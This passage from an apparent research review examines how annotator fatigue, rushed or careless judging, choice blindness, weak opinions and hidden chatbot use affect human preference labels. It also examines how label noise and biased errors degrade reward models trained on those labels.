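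Andersson and colleagues calculated that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers allowed for very large effects, so a small but real effect would count as evidence for no effect. A conventional one-sided test on the urgency ratings in the overlap period would give a p-value of about 0.03 in favour of decision fatigue. Any effect on the average rating was small, at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. However, the data don't show whether tired nurses made more mistakes, because nobody knew which ratings were correct, and errors in both directions could have cancelled out in the average.

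The nurses at the same service gave the top rating to 15% of calls around eight in the morning and 21% around midnight. The people who call at midnight probably have different problems, and they can't go to an ordinary clinic at that hour. A less careful analysis could easily have attributed the difference to decision fatigue. The same caution applies to annotation records whenever the items change over the day.

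### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Breast screening is a better test of vigilance, because cancer is rare and later tests show who had it. In England, two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as "highly skilled, pressurised, repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging", a description that could also apply to expert annotation.

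The two readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If both lose concentration towards the end, the same women get two inattentive readers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having one reader work backwards would help. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering almost 1.2 million women, to the same order or to opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The rates of recall and of disagreement between readers also hardly differed.

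One explanation is that there was little loss of concentration to correct. A single reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first (1% lower, with a range from 7% lower to 5% higher). But a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and vigilance might take longer to decline.

Many readers in the trial had gone through several batches without stopping, so in 2024 Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues used the time stamps to track them as they read up to 200 women's cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Cancer detection didn't change significantly, and overall accuracy improved because the readers recalled fewer healthy women.

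The researchers think the readers became more reluctant to recall women, as in the second row of the invented example, rather than worse at seeing cancer. That reluctance would ordinarily mean some cancers were missed. Few may have been missed here because the readers started out so cautious that the recalls they later stopped making were mostly of women with minimal signs. Some detections do seem to have been lost in Norway, where 148 radiologists read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases, false recalls fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%.

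Whether this is a vigilance decrement depends on the definition. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as either a fall in the hit rate or a rise in the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. By that definition, the English readers had a vigilance decrement even though they became more accurate.

The result for long sessions is also less certain than the one for single batches. The odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five extra women, with a confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. These figures are compatible with a loss of one detectable cancer in ten by the end of a long session. Readers also chose when to stop, and if they stopped when they felt tired, those still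 reading at the 200th case would be those who felt fine. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared sessions of similar length and found the same decline in recalls and reading time, so self-selection is unlikely to explain those two changes.

### From mammograms to model outputs

Annotation resembles mammography more than radar in that a chatbot's answer, like a mammogram, stays in view until the reader has finished with it, whereas a radar blip disappears. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the fact that mammograms stay in view is one reason the laboratory results didn't apply to mammography, along with readers' control over their own pace and their wish to prevent illness.

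Annotators may have less of that motivation. They seldom learn what became of a response they approved, whereas breast-screening readers have to read at least 5,000 cases a year and have their results audited. The mental work also differs, since a screening reader spends a minute or so searching an image, while WebGPT's annotators spent about ten minutes comparing each pair of answers. The Swedish nurses' calls are closer in length, at seven or eight minutes, but a worried caller probably holds attention better than a page of fluent text.

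For experienced professionals who control their own pace, the evidence against a large decline is fairly strong over half an hour of searching images and moderate over two hours. The results for nurses are moderate evidence that working most of a shift doesn't change the average decision much. For specialists who judge AI responses, the evidence is weak because it is indirect. The change in the readers' threshold seems the finding most likely to apply to them. An annotator who demands more and more evidence before marking a claim as false will score later responses more favourably, and if all annotators see the items in the same order, their average labels will be too favourable to the later responses.

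### Breaks, shorter sessions and changes of order

In laboratory experiments, breaks usually reduce the vigilance decrement, whether people choose them or the experimenter imposes them. The field results are less encouraging. The Swedish nurses rated calls much the same before and after a break. The breast-screening readers recalled more healthy women just after a break, and the most at the start of the day. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already examined the records of seven readers at one centre and found higher recall rates in the first ten cases after a break. Breaks may still be worthwhile for annotators' comfort, but a developer shouldn't assume that the labels just after a break are the best ones.

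Some official rules require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which staff who worked for 20 minutes at a time found simulated weapons and other threats as often as staff who worked for up to an hour and could stop when they liked. But detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly. If the same holds for annotation, a strict time limit on each item could do more harm than a long session at the annotator's own pace.

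The breast-screening trial, the strongest test of changing the order, found no benefit from reversing it. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator prevents everyone from seeing the same items late in a session. It won't make anyone more alert, but it takes almost no effort and spreads any change in standards over the whole dataset.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend several further measures but haven't tested them. They suggest that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together online. This would probably raise agreement, but if annotators agreed because they conferred, the higher agreement wouldn't mean the labels were better. They also suggest a warning when the average run of one label exceeds 1.8, but a careful annotator would trigger it whenever one label was common enough. Their proposal to repeat a small fixed set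 of items before each batch is more promising, because it would reveal drift directly.

Another idea is to give work to whoever is least tired. In a master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tests this on simulated annotators and reports fewer labelling errors with a system that takes mood and fatigue into account. Mortágua built a fatigue penalty of 2% or 4% into the simulation, so the result doesn't show that real annotators tire in this way.

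A developer could measure whether its own annotators become less accurate over a session by placing gold items at random points in it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 answers to these items from the first hour and as many from the last. That is manageable for a project with thousands of annotators but a lot for three students.

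## Careless answers, weak opinions and hidden use of chatbots

Even a well-rested annotator may give a bad label. She may skim a long response because the job rewards speed, answer a question on which she has no opinion because the form requires an answer, or paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice as her own.

### When a quick answer pays better

Satisficing means giving a merely acceptable answer to save effort, and the terms of a job can make it a rational choice. Suppose a company pays $1.25 for each comparison of two responses and expects it to take five minutes, or $15 an hour, but reading both responses properly takes ten. An annotator who reads them properly earns $7.50 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in five minutes earns $15.

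Gold items make skimming unprofitable only if failing them is expensive. Suppose 5% of the comparisons are gold items, and the skimmer gets 40% of them wrong while the careful annotator gets 15% wrong. In an average hour, the skimmer fails 12 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.24 gold items and the careful annotator fails 6 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.045. The skimmer earns an extra $7.50 for about 0.2 extra failures, so skimming is more profitable unless each failure costs the annotator more than about $38. If unclear instructions cause the careful annotator to fail 30% of the gold items, the break-even cost rises to $50, because careful reading then prevents fewer failures.

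These numbers are invented, but annotators describe similar terms in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for it in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of this group felt the times were often too short for accurate work. Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear. Suspensions had affected 31%, but workers complained that companies didn't explain them, and an unexplained suspension doesn't teach workers what to do differently.

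A worker at the data company Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former worker at Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI models, recalled being expected to turn around essay-length texts in five minutes. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and the worker earned nothing. A first-hand account in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes the same rule at an unnamed company, where a technical glitch could cost someone hours of pay.

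Preparation is often unpaid too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that Outlier mostly didn't pay for training and meetings. In the US survey, 53% of respondents said they received no pay for qualification tests. Workers who aren't paid to study the guidelines have a reason to skim those as well.

A company can also more or less openly ask raters to satisfice. Google used to encourage its raters to skip responses they lacked the expertise to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google changed the policy in late 2024 and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

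All of this is evidence about working conditions rather than error rates, because nobody checked the respondents' labels. The organizers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted the most dissatisfied workers. The sample also included content moderators and writers as well as people who compare responses. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short. This does less damage than skimming, because it leaves the dataset with too few long or difficult items but doesn't add wrong labels.

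Some evidence also counts against the simple economic explanation. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, crowd workers who needed to get only 70% of the test items right still averaged at least 93%. But each check took a few seconds, so rushing would have saved them very little time. The temptation to rush should be stronger when careful reading takes ten minutes.

Sabotage can also be a motive, alongside money and time. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an anonymous contractor who had worked for several AI companies and said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. This single account doesn't show how many others do the same.

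### Two hundred swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether crowd workers keep track of their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant a single reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead.

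Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". Participants missed or ignored 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The next page showed the reply they had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

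That kind of answer makes the most striking anecdote, but it wasn't the most common. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by the reply they fitted, then checked the results by hand:

| Written reason | Trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 |
| Fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen | 69 |
| Fitted the rejected reply now on the screen | 42 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

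The 69 reasons in the second row suggest that people had read the replies, formed a view and remembered it. Some may have written their reason from memory without rereading the page, and others may have noticed the swap and taken it for a glitch. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant said outright that the reply was the wrong one. Nine people who never said so still described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

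An annotator who fails to notice a swap didn't necessarily choose at random. She may have read both replies carefully, picked the better one for a good reason, and then trusted the heading on the next page. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the replies, so her original choice goes into the training data. Wu takes the result as evidence that preferences themselves are unstable, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because participants never had the chance to choose again.

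Some projects, including HelpSteer3, ask annotators for written justifications. Wu's study weakens the case for treating these as proof of care. More than half of the justifications in the study either fitted the wrong response or were as vague as "Good response. I like it". The rate might be lower on professional platforms, which Wu notes often keep both responses on the screen.

Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a better clue to their attention. If careful participants would have matched 63% of the labels, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original workers, and everyone else chose at random, then about 47% of the choices were careful (0.47 × 0.63 + 0.53 × 0.50 = 0.561). This estimate is very shaky because the 63% comes from a different sample of pairs. If Wu's pairs were harder, careful participants would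 have matched fewer of the labels too.

Earlier studies suggest that people are more likely to notice that their answers have been changed when they care about the subject. Participants noticed about 13% of swaps between photographs of faces, but 33% to 50% of reversals of their answers to moral and political questions. Annotators spend much of their time on questions that are closer to the photographs in this respect, such as which of two replies to a stranger is slightly better.

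### Answers without a settled opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question twice, months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion on the subject and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in annotation, and they call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. They also describe constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever she notices first.

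Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

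The PluriHarms figure overstates annotators' inconsistency because it includes four sets of prompts in which one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores could be correct. In the other three sets, which contained prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

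In PRISM, some people rated exactly the same reply more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical replies differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed four to problems such as confusion or careless reading.

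These classifications depend heavily on what the reply was about. The researchers treated erratic scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion on, but someone who entered scores without reading would have produced the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. That is fairly good evidence that the problem isn't confined to a few people who never read anything. It is weaker evidence against occasional lapses, since passing a check shows only that a person was paying attention at that moment. An experiment that varied pay or time could help distinguish lapses from a lack of opinion, because more time should reduce lapses but do little for someone who has no opinion.

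Labels that reflect weak opinions can still be useful. An annotator who would choose response A 75% of the time will contradict herself on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of repeated items, but her labels show which response she tends to favour. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such labels can be reasonable. They object when the choice changes because of something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, or when the annotator never had a preference. A "no preference" button, which HelpSteer3 lacked, would let annotators say when they don't have one.

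### Who disappears when developers filter

Removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms would change the results considerably, because they also rated prompts as less harmful. Ratings from the more consistent half of annotators were 13.2 points higher on average than those from the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only roughly half as much. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from the small groups typical of RLHF, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

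The flips show that filtering matters, but PluriHarms has no trusted answers that could show whether it makes the labels better. Filtering may also remove people with a legitimate point of view. For example, an annotator who thinks that engineering students and novelists have innocent reasons to ask about reactors might rate one version of the request 35 and the other 55, depending on who she imagines is asking. Another annotator, who considers every such request unacceptable, might give both versions 100, but his consistency wouldn't make him right about the harm.

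The rating scale may account for part of the link between consistency and severity. An annotator whose ratings sit near 100 has little room to vary, while one who rates near the middle can easily move 15 points in either direction. Their consistency could therefore differ even if both read with equal care.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a filter probably wouldn't silence one particular group. It would still remove a disproportionate number of permissive judgements. The researchers favour giving less weight to answers that pass only some consistency tests. Where answers fail every test, they would exclude them or change the way the question is asked. They leave open whether this would improve a reward model. Another option is to have the wavering annotator rate the request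 more than once and use her average of 45, which would reduce the noise and keep her more lenient view, but costs more.

### Passing the work to a chatbot

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a text summarization task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the rate varies widely by platform. In the summer of 2025 they paid 250 Americans to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and looked for signs of AI use such as pasted text. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so high ratings did not keep chatbot users out.

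Xu and Malkin also asked 50 of the Prolific participants not to use AI, and found no sign that any of them did. The request may have worked, but so few people on Prolific used AI without it that the difference could be due to chance.

Both studies involved writing, and neither measured preference labels. Xu and Malkin also counted any help with an open-ended answer, even with grammar. An annotator who only has to click on the better response may find it easier to guess than to copy a prompt and two long responses into a chatbot. A chatbot saves her more work if she also has to write a justification. The rate for preference labels could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

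When an annotator secretly uses a chatbot, its judgement may be better than the annotator's own, especially on a question such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. But the developer pays human rates for a judgement it could have bought for less than a cent. A model trained on these labels may also pick up another model's biases while its developer believes they are human preferences. If the labels were meant to check an AI judge against people, the comparison is partly between two AI systems.

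Hidden chatbot use also makes repeated labels less independent. Suppose three people label each item, a share p of annotators use a chatbot, and it gives them all the same label. Its label becomes the majority label whenever at least two of the three use it, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| Annotators who use the chatbot | Items on which it decides the majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
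| 33% | 25% |
| 80% | 90% |

These numbers would be lower if annotators used different chatbots or sometimes overruled them. But agreement between annotators would rise with chatbot use, so a developer who measured quality by agreement might think the labels were improving.

### What is known about specialists

Specialists also face pressure to satisfice. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour to mathematicians for writing difficult problems. Half of the tasks it assigned them were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If the AI model solved a problem quickly, the writer earned nothing for it. A model is likely to be marked wrong on a problem whose official answer is wrong, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam discovered, so these terms could reward mistakes while paying less for the reviews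 meant to catch them.

High pay doesn't necessarily stop annotators from skimming. In the earlier example, skimming was worthwhile unless a failed gold item cost the annotator more than $38, or about two and a half hours' pay at $15 an hour. At $150 an hour, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports for some specialists, the break-even cost is ten times higher but still equals two and a half hours' pay. The deterrent depends on how many hours of future work the annotator would lose. Bianet describes even the most elite workers as expendable, and someone who expects the project to end next week has less to lose by skimming.

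Weak or unstable opinions probably affect both groups. The business experts in Lin and colleagues' study changed most of their scores after three months, although nobody knows whether the cause was inattention, a real change of mind or the lack of a firm view. There is no comparable evidence on choice blindness, because Wu didn't test professional annotators. A pharmacist would presumably notice if she were wrongly told she had chosen the reply that permits ibuprofen with warfarin, but she might do no better than anyone else if the two replies differed only in tone.

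The evidence about specialists' use of chatbots comes from journalists. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarizes a New Scientist investigation that found many people paid to train advanced models were using chatbots for the work, against company rules. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one interviewee admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

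Cox was also told that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Even if this is accurate, it isn't enough to work out the rate of chatbot use. If a company had dismissed 50 of its 5,000 contractors for using chatbots, the true share of users would be 1% if it had caught all of them and 10% if it had caught one in ten.

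## What attention lapses do to the trained model

Any large project ends up with some careless labels in its training data. The harm depends mainly on how annotators choose when their attention lapses. Random choices weaken the training signal, but the reward model can still learn which responses people prefer. If inattentive annotators all fall back on the same habit, such as choosing the longer response, the reward model learns that habit too.

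### From lapses to wrong labels

Suppose careful annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p. An annotator judges a share η of her items with care (her commitment rate) and flips a coin on the rest. She can choose A carefully, with probability ηp, or by luck, with probability (1 − η)/2. The probability that her label favours A is the sum:

q = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Liu and colleagues use this model, and a version of it goes back to one of the first systems trained on human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds to respond. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any response was random (η = 0.9), reasoning that people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The plain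 Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for this, because its predicted chance of a "wrong" choice falls towards zero as the score gap grows. The researchers assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring how often the contractors lapsed.

When an annotator lapses and answers by coin flip, half of her flips match the answer she would have given with full attention. A lapse rate of 10% therefore reverses about 5% of labels, and a lapse rate of 1 − η reverses (1 − η)/2 of them. Most of the experiments report the share of reversed labels, which is half the lapse rate. An experiment that reverses 30% of labels thus simulates annotators who lapse on 60% of items.

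The formula can also be written as q − ½ = η(p − ½). Lapses pull every pair towards an even split by the same factor, η. If most careful annotators prefer A, most labels will still favour A on average, as long as η is above zero.

### What a plain reward model learns

Given enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model sets the score gap between two responses to ln(q / (1 − q)). The table shows the results for η = 0.9.

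| Careful annotators who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Score gap without lapses | Score gap with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.0% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 77.0% | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.60 | 2.77 |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 6.91 | 2.93 |

Attention lapses never change the order, but they shrink the clearest differences the most. Since 5% of labels will always go the wrong way, the gap between A and B can't exceed 2.94, even if every careful annotator prefers A.

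This uneven shrinkage can matter when the reward model scores responses unlike those it trained on. Suppose a dangerous error lowers a response's score by 4.60, a small improvement in style raises it by 0.41, and the effects add up. Outweighing the error would take 12 such improvements. With the smaller score gaps that the model learns from labels containing lapses, eight would be enough. Random lapses could therefore lead the model to rank a polished but dangerous answer too high, even though they don't reverse the expected result for a pair that annotators compared.

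Lapses also make labels less informative. On a close pair, the number of labels needed to detect which response people prefer grows roughly with 1/η², so it takes about 23% more labels at η = 0.9 and four times as many at η = 0.5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a related result for random Bradley-Terry noise. In a set of 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. The trend the researchers had found with clean labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that this much noise needs more comparisons to average out.

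### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the experiment on unnoticed swaps, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) on the results. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

The average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, called the reward margin, fell by half when Wu reversed 16.3% of labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These figures correspond to lapses on about 33% and 65% of items. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model gave the chosen response the higher score, held up much better. These are the results for DeBERTa:

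| Labels reversed | Equivalent lapse rate | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 |

The lapse formula predicts that margins can shrink while accuracy holds, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Wu stresses that a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the damage, but a smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every margin shrank by half, the model would rank all responses exactly as before.

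The two halving points depend partly on how each model learns, as well as on the labels. By the formula, a model that fitted its labels perfectly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of them were wrong, or sooner if most pairs were clear. DeBERTa lost half its margin before the 25% point, but Gemma lost it after. Gemma's halving point also comes from a fitted curve, since Wu didn't test any level between 30% and 50%.

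Changes on individual pairs are stronger evidence of damage than the change in overall accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's preference changed on about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. With 30% reversed, its preference changed on 20% of pairs. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs, especially on close pairs.

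Results were similar for a larger model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on the HelpSteer2 data after replacing some labels with random ones. The share replaced is directly comparable to a lapse rate. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random and 75.7% with half random. It fell close to guessing, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random.

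### From reward model to responses

To estimate whether reversed labels make a language model's answers worse, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose among up to 64 of them. The reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the chosen responses. Its own choices scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. This gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and it disappeared when 50% were reversed.

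Every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, still gave its own choice a higher score as N grew. This was bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer therefore can't treat a rising reward score as evidence of better responses. The judge in this experiment was also a model trained on imperfect labels, so the results show how far the other models departed from it, not necessarily how much worse people would find the responses.

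An earlier study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), trained the language model itself, using T5, a family of Google models now several generations old. A large reward model supplied the "true" preferences for summaries and chatbot replies. The researchers reversed a share of these preferences, trained a smaller language model on them with direct preference optimization, and measured how often the reward model scored its output above the same model's output before this training.

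When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but it made the model worse at 50%, when the labels were pure noise.

The steep part of the curve starts when annotators choose at random on about 80% of items. Few projects should get near that level through lapses alone. But Gao and colleagues' starting labels contained no disagreement, because the preferred response was always the one that the large reward model scored higher. Real labels also reflect differences of taste and honest mistakes, so a project could reach the steep part with fewer lapses.

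Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs with a weak true preference. This didn't help with random reversals, because they were equally common among weak and strong preferences. It did help when reversals were concentrated on the weak ones, even though the best threshold removed more than half the data. A developer would probably gain less, since the researchers decided what to discard using the large reward model's true scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

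### Close pairs and consistent mistakes

Which pairs are mislabeled may matter as much as how many. In a further test, Wu reversed all the labels on either the closest 30% of pairs or the clearest 30%. Reversing the labels on the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing those on the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

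Wu argues that this makes inattention especially dangerous, because people are most likely to lose track of a choice when their preference is weak. But Wu reversed the label on every close pair, which trained the model on thousands of examples that were consistently wrong. Lapses can't have that effect, because even if annotators flipped a coin on every close pair, only about half the labels would be reversed, and the pairs would become uninformative.

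Gao and colleagues' results support this reading. In one condition, they made errors more likely on close pairs but never more likely than correct labels. This did about as much harm as the same overall rate of errors spread evenly over all pairs. The small effect of Wu's reversal of the clearest pairs is harder to explain, since a label that contradicts a confident prediction causes the largest update to a Bradley-Terry model. Wu attributes the small effect to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what the model learns, but the finding comes from one dataset and needs replication.

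### Errors that share a direction

Instead of choosing at random, an annotator in a hurry might always click the response on the left. If the software shuffles the two sides, this does no more harm than choosing at random, because the better response is equally likely to be on either side. Shuffling doesn't help if the annotator always clicks the longer response.

Let p now be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the longer response. If lapsed annotators always choose it, the labels favour it with probability

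q = ηp + (1 − η)

Suppose careful people prefer the shorter response by 55% to 45%. With η = 0.9, annotators choose the longer one with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505, which reverses the preference. With η = 0.7, even a 70% to 30% preference for the shorter response becomes a 51% majority for the longer one.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random errors with errors linked to length. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's data, and measured how often it ranked pairs correctly.

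| Labels reversed | Accuracy, random reversals | Accuracy, reversals linked to length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels according to length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily, which suggests considerable variation between training runs, but the difference between random and length-based reversals is large. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate noisy labels, kept 58.8% accuracy with 40% random reversals but fell to 44.9%, worse than guessing, when the reversals depended on length.

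Random errors may also increase a model's reliance on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its DeBERTa score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half the labels reversed, the rank correlation was 0.39, although the scores were all close together. The half-reversed labels contained no information about length, so the pattern must have come from the pretrained model or the training process. If random lapses weaken the real signal enough, a tendency like this may have more influence on which response scores higher.

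### Could stress shift everyone's choices?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators' working conditions could push their errors in one direction. They hypothesize that people under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation over replies that move on to practical help.

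If a share f of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. This shift doesn't average out with more annotators, because it always favors the comforting reply.

Reinforcement learning can then enlarge this bias. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Under ideal training with a penalty of strength λ, a change of Δr in the score gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the favoured one by e^(Δr/λ). Raising the preference for the comforting reply from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap, so with λ = 0.1 that reply becomes about 3.3 times as likely relative to the other. Real training stops short of this ideal. The same calculation applies to a bias towards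 length or any other feature.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. They draw on research about content moderators, who often work under distressing conditions but do a different job. Annotators' judgements could shift in the same direction over time, since breast-screening readers called back fewer women for further tests as a session went on, but that finding doesn't show that strain makes annotators favour comforting replies.

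The most direct of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating replies should grow with their total exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require companies' records of who labelled what and when, and would have to account for changes in the tasks over time.

The other predictions concern finished models. For example, an affected model should offer unusually strong validation when a user is distressed, but not when the user asks a factual question. Its developer could have trained it to do this on purpose, so the pattern alone wouldn't reveal the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, but only to check whether their measures of comforting language work. They also propose comparing annotators under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, which would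 test the cause much better but would need ethical review.

### A loss that expects mistakes

A developer who knows roughly how often labels are wrong can account for this in training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss function for training on labels that have a probability ε of being reversed. If annotators choose at random when their attention lapses, ε is (1 − η)/2, where η is the share of labels given attentively. A 10% lapse rate therefore gives ε = 0.05.

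Take a pair for which the reward model gives A a 99% chance of being preferred, but the annotator chose B. The model starts with the probability it gave to her choice, here p = 0.01. It then works out how likely it was to see this label, given that labels are sometimes wrong:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059

The penalty under the tolerant loss is −ln q, or 2.83, compared with 4.61 under the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The more important difference is in the gradient with respect to the score gap, which has magnitude 1 − p under the plain loss and (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)/q under the tolerant loss.

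| Model's probability for the annotator's choice | Push, plain loss | Push, tolerant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
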